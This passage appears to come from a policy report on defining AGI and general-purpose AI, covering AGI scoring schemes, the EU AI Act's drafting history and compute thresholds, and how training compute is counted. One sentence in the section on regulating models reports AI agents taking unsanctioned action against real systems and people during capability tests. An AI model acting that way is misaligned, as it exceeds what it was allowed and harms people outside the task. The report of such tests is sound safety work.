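Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supplied the number that the grid lacks. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and turn this into a score from 0% to 100%. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by studying which test results tend to go together in people, and on which most modern intelligence tests draw. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points:

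| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

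Both models scored zero for storing memories, meaning that neither could keep learning from its experiences as a person does. Users worked around this by pasting whole documents into the conversation, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "contortion" because it uses a strength to cover for a weakness. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models, so GPT-5's total score is a poor guide to what models can do in December 2026.

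A theory of human intelligence may not apply to AI models. People who do well in one of these domains tend to do well in the others, so an examiner can learn a lot about a person from a few tests. Models' abilities are much more uneven, or "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering events from the previous week, a combination that would suggest a neurological problem in a person.

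When domain scores are this uneven, the overall result depends on how the evaluator combines them. As percentages, GPT-5's scores include 90% for general knowledge and 40% for working memory. The ordinary average across all domains is 57%, which suggests a system more than halfway to AGI. If the overall score is instead the lowest domain score, it is 0%, because the model stores no long-term memories.

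If the developer then adds a modest memory that raises that one domain from 0% to 30%, and changes nothing else, the average rises only from 57% to 60%, while the weakest-domain score rises from 0% to 30%. A third method, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so any zero makes the result zero. It would rise from 0% to about 54%. The same improvement to the model can therefore look small or large depending on how the scores are combined.

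*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues for the stricter methods, saying that strength in one faculty can't make up for the complete absence of another. Using a slightly earlier set of scores, Fourati gives GPT-5 58% by the ordinary average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean, the strictest of the three. The 16% depends on the tiny positive number he substitutes for GPT-5's zero, without which the geometric mean would also be 0%. His preferred measure averages the results over a range of strictness and gives GPT-5 24%.

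Fourati is probably right about the meaning of "general", and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would be seriously impaired. But a safety law based on a model's score in its weakest domain would have exempted GPT-5 entirely, even though a model can help someone write malicious software without long-term memory.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's successor to its 2023 grid, also uses ten faculties, including attention and social cognition. It reports a profile showing the share of people a system outperforms on each faculty, rather than a total score. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This is a lower standard than the 2023 grid's comparison with skilled adults, so the same model could look better on the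 new scale without having improved.

### AGI in a contract and "Super Intelligence" in an order

OpenAI and Microsoft made a commercial agreement depend on the term AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Morris and colleagues, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the companies' original partnership, Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, but it could have lost access to later technology if the board judged that this vague definition had been met, and OpenAI stood to gain from that judgment.

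The companies reportedly also considered a financial test, under which AGI meant an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. An accountant can check a profit figure, and it may be a reasonable proxy for dividing revenue between two companies. But it would be a bad test for safety, because the company earns the profit only after selling the system to a great many people.

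In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a revised agreement that took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI's board. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The announcement did not give a test for the panel to apply, although both companies had strong reasons to settle the definition. The decision also mattered less than before, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

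On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government, on the same day that technology companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far better than people at almost everything, which occupy the bottom right corner of the DeepMind grid. The order describes frontier systems in grand terms, but its definition clause gives the new term exactly the same scope as the old one, so it also covers a bank's credit-scoring program (clause quoted in Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*).

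Bello objects that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. The legal damage looks small, because Congress can still set a threshold under another name. Political damage is more likely, because a warning that a company is close to building superintelligence means little to an official whose department already uses the word for ordinary software such as spam filters. The US government has also pressed other governments to adopt the term. In October the steering committee of the International Monetary Fund avoided both names and wrote "advanced intelligence technologies".

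### Whether a regulator could use any of these measures

A law needs a result that a company can predict and a court can check. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't provide one because nobody can compute it, and the 2023 grid has no official tasks. Hendrycks and his coauthors propose a score that comes closer, but they expect different graders to reach different totals and readers to decide which grader they find reasonable. That is acceptable in a research paper but too unpredictable a basis for a fine of several million euros.

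The ARC tests are the most practical of the group, with private tasks, a human baseline and published conditions. But a fixed pass mark can go out of date quickly, since the best score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. ARC Prize plans harder versions, which is good research practice. If a statute referred to "the current ARC test", however, ARC Prize would be deciding whom the law covers each time it changed the games, and if it named one version instead, developers could train for it.

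Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept secret and an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the scores. But they also report large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own abilities. Google DeepMind could help design the tests but shouldn't choose them, because it is one of the companies such a law would regulate. A public body with its own technical staff would be a better administrator. In the EU, the obvious candidate is the AI Office, which can already test models and hire outside experts. It would have to fix the harness, the human comparison group and the method of combining scores in advance, because each of those choices could change the outcome.

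Even a well-run test of general intelligence would be a poor way to decide when safety duties apply. Hendrycks and colleagues list an AI that can engineer a pandemic and one that can attack power grids as separate categories, either of which could arrive before AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, concludes that policy should depend on specific dangerous abilities, since a system that doesn't count as AGI because it can't fold clothes can still threaten national security.

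Generality still matters for a law, but at a much lower level than AGI. To decide whether to supervise a model separately from its uses, a regulator only needs to know whether the model can do many unrelated things, which is roughly level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. ChatGPT-3.5 passed that point in 2022, and this was clear without a formula.

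## From regulating uses to regulating general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, proposed to regulate AI according to its use and had no test of how general a model was. The EU's legislators agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models only in December 2023.

### How the 2021 proposal sorted software

A company could work out its position under the proposal in three steps:

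1. Does the software use a listed technique? Annex I named machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical methods. The software also had to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.
2. What is its intended purpose? The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, answered this itself in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.
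3. Is that purpose on the high-risk list? Annex III covered eight areas, including education, employment, access to credit, policing and border control.

Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the proposed Act as combining a broad definition of AI with a set of defined uses. The definition was broad enough to include MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, so the proposal sorted systems mostly by their use.

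A program built with machine learning to rank job applications is high-risk if its brochure offers it for shortlisting candidates, because Annex III includes the screening of applications. The developer has to register the program in a public EU database and monitor it after sale. If it malfunctions in a way that breaches applicants' fundamental rights, perhaps by marking down women, the developer must report this within 15 days of finding out. The authorities get full access to the training and testing data. These rules appear in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), a later draft that reprints the Commission's wording with changes marked.

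The final Act still treats hiring tools as high-risk, but the duties have yet to start. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that many people considered the original start date of 2 August 2026 unrealistic. According to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both proposed 2 December 2027 for the whole of Annex III. Hiring tools now have the same deadline as credit scoring.

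A general language model passes the first step because it uses machine learning and produces content. At the second step, its developer can truthfully write that the model works with text and has no specific purpose. That leaves nothing to look up at the third step, so the high-risk duties don't apply, even though the model may rank applicants as well as the specialised program does.

If an employer pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose model and asks for the best ten, the employer is using AI to screen job applications, a purpose the developer never declared. The law could hold the employer responsible, but the employer has never seen the training data and could not document it for an inspector.

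Without new legislation, the Commission would have been able to revise the definition of AI and add systems to the high-risk list, but only systems intended for an area already in Annex III and at least as risky as those on the list, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). It could have added a new kind of hiring tool, but not a model that had no intended area. Such models already existed. OpenAI had been offering customers access to its language model GPT-3 since 2020.

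### The Council exempts general-purpose systems, then changes its mind

Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted the first article on the problem, Article 52a, dated 29 November 2021. Under it, selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not by itself bring that system under the Act. Anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on the duties. In the hiring example, the provider would be the employer or a recruitment software company.

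This made it clear to the authorities whom to hold responsible, but it left the model's developer with almost no duties. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, added that the developer should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that build on its system. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties of their own, so a recruitment company that needed the training data could not have relied on getting it.

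The same recital shows that people used the term "general purpose" differently in 2021, to describe how many products a component could go into rather than how many things it could do. The Council of the EU gave as examples systems for image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. Most of these systems are narrow because each does one task. A speech recogniser only turns sound into words, but it is useful in cars, courtrooms and call centres.

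France and then the Czech Republic took over the drafting in 2022. By October, general-purpose systems had their own title near the front of the draft law, and the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) added fines for providers who broke its rules. The Council unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Under that position, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, which reversed the previous year's exemption. DLA Piper's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains that the Council left how they would apply to an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission would write later on the basis of an impact assessment. The law firm still used speech recognition software as its example of a general-purpose system.

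BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems defied the logic of a risk-based law, and that the Commission had not included such regulation. The federation was right about the logic, because a law that assigns risk to uses cannot rate a system that has no particular use. But that could equally be a reason to add to the law, and BusinessEurope's request for an impact assessment was easier to defend than leaving the gap in the law.

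### ChatGPT and Parliament's "foundation models"

The Council's drafts of the Act show that governments were working on general-purpose AI a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Slovenian text even mentioned "generative AI systems". The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release.

ChatGPT probably had more effect on the European Parliament, which had not yet voted. Anyone could now watch one product draft a contract, fix a computer program and write a school essay, so a law built around declared purposes looked much less complete than it had in 2021. The timing is only circumstantial evidence of this influence, and the concept Parliament adopted already existed. Researchers at Stanford had introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021.

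Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. Regardless of how customers used the model, its developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and register the model. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

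The Council had proposed regulating systems with many uses, but Parliament wanted to regulate the trained network inside them instead. A speech recogniser fits the Council's idea of a general-purpose system, but it is a poor example of what Parliament called a foundation model because it has hardly any generality of output.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text in negotiations called trilogues. The first took place on the day of Parliament's vote, and by late October the negotiators had held four and settled some of the less controversial parts, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

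The deal of December 2023 kept binding rules but divided them into two tiers. Every developer of a "general-purpose AI model", the term that replaced "foundation model", has documentation and copyright duties. Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act also kept its list of high-risk uses. A recruitment company that builds a hiring tool on a language model is therefore responsible for the tool, and the model's developer must give the company the information it needs.

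### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is one long sentence, and nearly every phrase in it settles something that the earlier drafts had left open or decided differently:

- "an AI model": The definition applies to the trained network, and the Act defines a "general-purpose AI system" separately as one based on such a model.
- "including where" the developer trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale": This describes the usual way to make such a model, but the word "including" means that it is not a condition. A developer cannot escape by finding another training method, as a company might have hoped to do under a closed list of techniques.
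- "displays significant generality": The model has to be broad. The Act gives no measure of breadth.
- "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks": What counts is what the model can do, even if every customer uses it for the same thing. "Competently" presumably excludes a model that attempts everything and does it badly.
- "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market": A developer has the same status whether it offers the model as a download, through an API or inside an application.
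- "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications": This is what remains of the Council's idea from 2021. A speech recogniser satisfies this phrase easily but does not satisfy the two about generality and tasks.
- An exception at the end leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

A developer using this definition in 2024 could easily have classified GPT-4 or a chess program, but the definition included no measurable criterion for classifying a model somewhere between them.

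### The 10²³ criterion

The Commission supplied a number in July 2025. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose, as a first indication, if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP.
- It can generate language (text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

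The Commission considered it infeasible to list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do. It also wanted a test that many companies, some of them small, could apply cheaply. It started from Recital 98 of the Act, which treats a model as sufficiently general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data.

That recital mentions two quantities, the size of the model and the amount of data. Training compute combines them, because it is roughly proportional to their product. The Commission found that 10²³ FLOP was typical for models of about a billion parameters trained on large amounts of data. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, is large enough for the recital, but the criterion excludes it because its training took far less than 10²³ FLOP. That seems right, since GPT-2 did most of its tasks badly.

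The European Commission justifies the condition about outputs differently, saying that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It counts computer code as text. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission included them because they can produce a wide variety of pictures.

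The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows. The law firm Freshfields points out that the increase means fewer models presumptively qualify. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of the billion-parameter models in the draft's examples had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, so it decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

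The Commission raised the threshold tenfold to fit its view of which developers the law was for, without any new evidence about how much computing makes a model general. This was not improper, but it makes 10²³ a poor answer to the scientific question of where generality begins.

### Exceptions in both directions

The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality or cannot do a wide range of tasks competently. A model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has that breadth. The Commission works through these examples:

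| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Language model without a wide range of abilities | 10²² | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Reading text aloud | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Upscaling or repairing images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
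| Making music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Making sound effects, with some poor speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The chess and weather models fail the criterion because they produce neither language nor pictures from text. They are also narrow, which confirms the result. The transcription model meets the criterion because a transcript is text, so only the exception excludes it. Speech recognition was a standard example of general-purpose AI in 2021, but by 2025 it had become a standard example of what the term excludes, although the software still performed the same task.

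In its entry for image upscaling, the Commission says that an upscaler meets the criterion because it can generate images, but the criterion covers only images generated from text. An upscaler starts from a picture, so it probably fails the criterion. The conclusion is the same either way, but the reasoning would be little help to a company with a less obvious image model.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In practice, though, the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A company that trained a language model with 10²⁴ FLOP and called it narrow would be taking a considerable risk.

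A rough test is easier to accept at this level, however, because a mistake affects who must do paperwork rather than whether a model is banned. The European Commission lists the basic duties as technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, plus an authorised representative for developers outside the EU. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from some of these.

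### What "significant generality" leaves undecided

The exceptions send every difficult case back to the words of Article 3(63), which leave at least four things open.

One open question is how to count tasks. Translating from French to German and from German to Polish could be two tasks or one. A model that writes only computer code meets the criterion for a general-purpose model if it is large enough, because code counts as text. Its developer could call programming a single task, while a regulator could point out that the model builds websites, analyses data and finds security flaws. Both descriptions are accurate, and the Act gives no basis for choosing between them.

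The standard for "competently" is also undefined. The drafters did not say whether a model has to match an amateur, a professional or other models. The choice of comparison can change the result, as it did for the AGI scales. It is unclear whether the model must perform the tasks as released or can use fine-tuning and software tools.

A third problem is that a model can have broad abilities without generating language. A model that controls a robot might fold laundry, load a dishwasher and sort parcels. Because it produces movements, it fails the criterion and could count as general-purpose only under the exception for unusually broad models. The Commission's argument that language gives a model the widest abilities is a good one for 2025, but it is based on existing models and could become outdated.

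Finally, the word "exceptionally" reflects an assumption that models below 10²³ FLOP will rarely be general. If developers learn to build broad models with less computing, the exception would apply often, and many small companies would have to judge "significant generality" for themselves. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and has kept the option of using benchmarks instead. If it used them, it would have to choose the tasks and the pass mark, a decision it avoided in 2025.

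This matters mainly for specialised models trained on a large scale, and for companies trying to find out whether they have any duties. The best-known models are so far above any plausible threshold that their status is obvious.

### What other governments have written

Most governments outside the EU have not defined general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They found 101 relevant instruments, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills. Of these, 59 (58%) contained provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it.

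The other 42 contained 52 definitions. Just over two-thirds did not mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. These tended to list kinds of content, such as text and images, and eighteen simply defined generative AI by what it produces. Such definitions draw a different boundary from the EU's. For example, a program that only writes music is generative, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose. The EU is not entirely consistent, though, since half of its practical test for general-purpose models is a list of outputs.

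Legally binding instruments were rarely precise. Only five of the twenty defined general-purpose AI or something similar: the AI Act, two Korean texts, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts. Nearly half of the non-binding documents did. Only the EU and Korea used a capability trigger, such as training compute, or let an authority designate models. Elsewhere, developers have to decide whether a description fits their model.

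Five researchers did the coding in June and July 2026, working from the original legal texts. A document counted as having a definition only if it stated what the class was, so a passing mention of "foundation models" was not enough. They then checked each definition for six features:

- large scale
- ability to do a variety of tasks
- training on vast amounts of unlabelled data
- use as a base for other systems
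- advanced performance
- potential for high impact

They also recorded how each definition brought a model into scope, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The most common feature was training on unlabelled data, which appeared in 22 of the 52 definitions.

Only the EU's definitions had all six features, but Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU was bound to score well because they had built the list partly from the AI Act. They did not choose the twenty jurisdictions at random, and they deliberately left out the United States and China, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. The team relied partly on AI translation for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. They were able to test one possible distortion by removing the twelve instruments that had qualified only because they defined generative AI, and the overall pattern became stronger.

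The 58% figure overstates the problem, because the study also included laws written in neutral language if they named a harm specific to this kind of AI, such as voice cloning, and expressly covered AI-generated material. A ban on using a cloned voice to commit fraud does not need to define a general-purpose model. Missing definitions are a more serious problem when a law places a duty on the model's developers, who cannot tell whether the law applies to them. The existing definitions also differ in what they cover. Of the 52, half describe a model, only four describe a system in the EU's sense, and many of the rest do not make clear whether they cover a model or a system.

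### Whether a general-purpose model is the right thing to regulate

Wang and colleagues would not try to repair these definitions, because they think a general-purpose model is usually the wrong target for regulation. Specialised programs for hiring, lending and choosing tenants all inform decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about whether those decisions are fair and can be explained, and one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write a children's story, draft a legal brief or produce insecure software. The story may be unsuitable for children, and the brief may cite invented cases or breach client confidentiality. Different bodies of law already deal with these problems, and the model's size is not relevant to any of them.

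On responsibility, Wang and colleagues argue that the maker of a specialised program knows what the customer will do with it, but the maker of a general-purpose model often cannot know. Courts generally hold people liable for harm they could have foreseen, and they do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes arranged by phone. Wang and colleagues still do not excuse model developers, because a few large companies control the models that everyone else builds on. The comparison with telephones is also imperfect, because model developers choose what information goes into their product and telephone makers do not.

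Some American bills define one kind of AI but set rules suited to another. A New York bill defined AI as software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, then set rules against the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters), which is a concern about generative models. A New Mexico bill made the opposite mistake. It covered systems that generate content but required companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement suits a credit score, whose factors a lender can list, but nobody can usefully list the factors behind a paragraph written by a language model.

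Wang and colleagues do allow a law to use technical properties such as training compute as proxies, under three conditions:

1. Regulating the activity or its consequences is demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology itself or the way someone has configured it.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

Their model case for the first condition is nuclear safety, where a government cannot wait for a meltdown and then punish the operator, so it controls the materials and the plant. They accept that general-purpose AI carries a risk of catastrophe that specialised AI does not, through engineered weapons or loss of control, and that this can justify acting early. Even then, they would look for other places to intervene. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory as well as advice, so governments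 can also screen orders for biological materials and license the researchers who work with them.

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk arguably meet all three conditions, but its basic duties for models above 10²³ FLOP seem to fail the second, because a missing technical document is not a catastrophe. Those duties are still useful, because the recruitment company from the earlier example cannot meet its own obligations without information that only the model's developer has. This suggests that the conditions are too strict for low-burden duties to share information, for which the third condition alone would probably be enough. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as a proxy for how broad a model is, so the objection that compute is a poor guide to harm applies less to that threshold than to one meant to identify dangerous models.

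The main reply to the case for regulating uses is that training determines some risks before anyone chooses a use. Schwab and colleagues give the example of a model that can generate sexual images of children. This ability depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, and the images can appear wherever the model is available. A law against making such images is necessary, but the police can enforce it only after someone has made one. In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

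Wang and colleagues are closer to this view than their general argument suggests. Their examples of justified technical rules include requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people who have not consented, because the harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo.

A model can also cause harm when it has no use in the ordinary sense. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A law based on intended purpose would have been hard to apply, because the only purpose was to find out what the models could do.

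Fine-tuning, prompts and software tools can all change how a model behaves after training, so a check at the end of training will miss some dangers. A regulator can address this by retesting the model after significant changes.

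## How training compute is counted and where laws set thresholds

The European Commission's 10²³ FLOP is the lowest of the main compute thresholds, below the AI Act's 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ in three US state laws. Before training begins, a developer may need to estimate a model's total training compute to know which thresholds it will cross.

### Two ways to make the estimate

One method needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D. A token is a word or part of a word. For most language models, training compute C is roughly:

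C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. Correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The computer calculates how a change in the parameter would affect the error. It also calculates how a change in the parameter's input would affect the error, because earlier layers of the network need that result for their own corrections. Each of these calculations takes a multiplication and an addition.

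The European Commission gives this formula in its 2025 guidelines and cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The formula applies to "dense" models, in which every token passes through the whole network. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N should be the number of parameters a token uses.

The formula also ignores the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the passage. The Commission considers this omission acceptable if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage, a condition that practically every language model meets. This appears to be a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues instead compare one-twelfth of the number of tokens with the network's width (how many numbers it holds for each token), which is far smaller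 than the number of parameters. A network 16,000 numbers wide reaches that limit at about 190,000 tokens, so a developer that trains on very long documents could follow the guidelines and still undercount its compute.

For two models that Meta released in 2024, the formula gives:

- Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

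In the other method, which is based on hardware, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, training an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips that can do 300 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5, or about 10²³ FLOP.

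This method is useful for models whose size is secret. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take about 108 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

Utilisation is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range of 20% to 60% for past training runs, so an outsider who has to guess could be wrong by a factor of three. An H100's peak speed also doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, at any precision, and accepts an error of up to 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold.

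### The thresholds in law

| Text | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU Commission guidelines | 10²³ | First indication that a model is general-purpose | In use, not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
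| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Status as a frontier model | In force |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10²⁶ | Safety duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Status as a frontier model | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Status as a frontier model | Starts in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Status as a frontier model | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 10²⁶ | Status as a frontier model | Bill |

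President Biden's 2023 order introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order, but California legislators had already used the higher threshold in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, the training also had to cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

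At the time, the compute and cost conditions were roughly equivalent. An H100 running at half speed needs about 56 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which costs $112 million at a plausible rental price of $2 an hour. But as computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted more and more models above 10²⁶.

SB 53 dropped the cost condition. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a small loophole, since a developer could otherwise train with whole-number arithmetic and claim to have used no floating-point operations.

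New York's original RAISE Act also set a minimum cost of $100 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that act's definition with California's, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Illinois law kept the threshold.

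Congress may also adopt the state definition. The draft Great American AI Act matches it, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the related FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, which would let officials adjust its threshold by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By contrast, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without a compute threshold and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

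If a developer released the three example models today, the EU and the states would treat them like this:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, basic duties | Not a frontier model |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Frontier model |

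All three were on the market before the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Llama 3.1 405B falls between the EU's compute threshold and California's, which is ten times higher. In the EU its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, while in California it would not even owe a transparency report. The developer could try to rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the duties continue while officials consider the case. Pointing to safeguards would not help, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The best argument would be that the model is no longer among the most advanced, which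 is surely true by now of a model from 2024.

### What goes into the total

Developers now use a lot of compute outside pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Developers also use models to write training examples, known as synthetic data.

For the 10²³ threshold, the European Commission counts only operations that contribute directly to changing the model's parameters. For 10²⁵ it uses a wider total, cumulative compute, which should cover everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes:

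- pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- writing synthetic data that the public cannot get, including examples the developer threw away
- training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one

It leaves out:

- writing synthetic data that is publicly available
- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something
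- training a separate model that served as this one's teacher, or one that scored its answers

The rule on discarded data can greatly change the compute total. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. If training on one answer counts as 6 units, training on ten takes 60 and writing all 100 takes 200. A developer that reported only the training would leave out more than three-quarters of the 260-unit total.

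The three state laws are much less detailed. The compute total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. None of the definitions mentions synthetic data, gives a formula or allows a margin of error.

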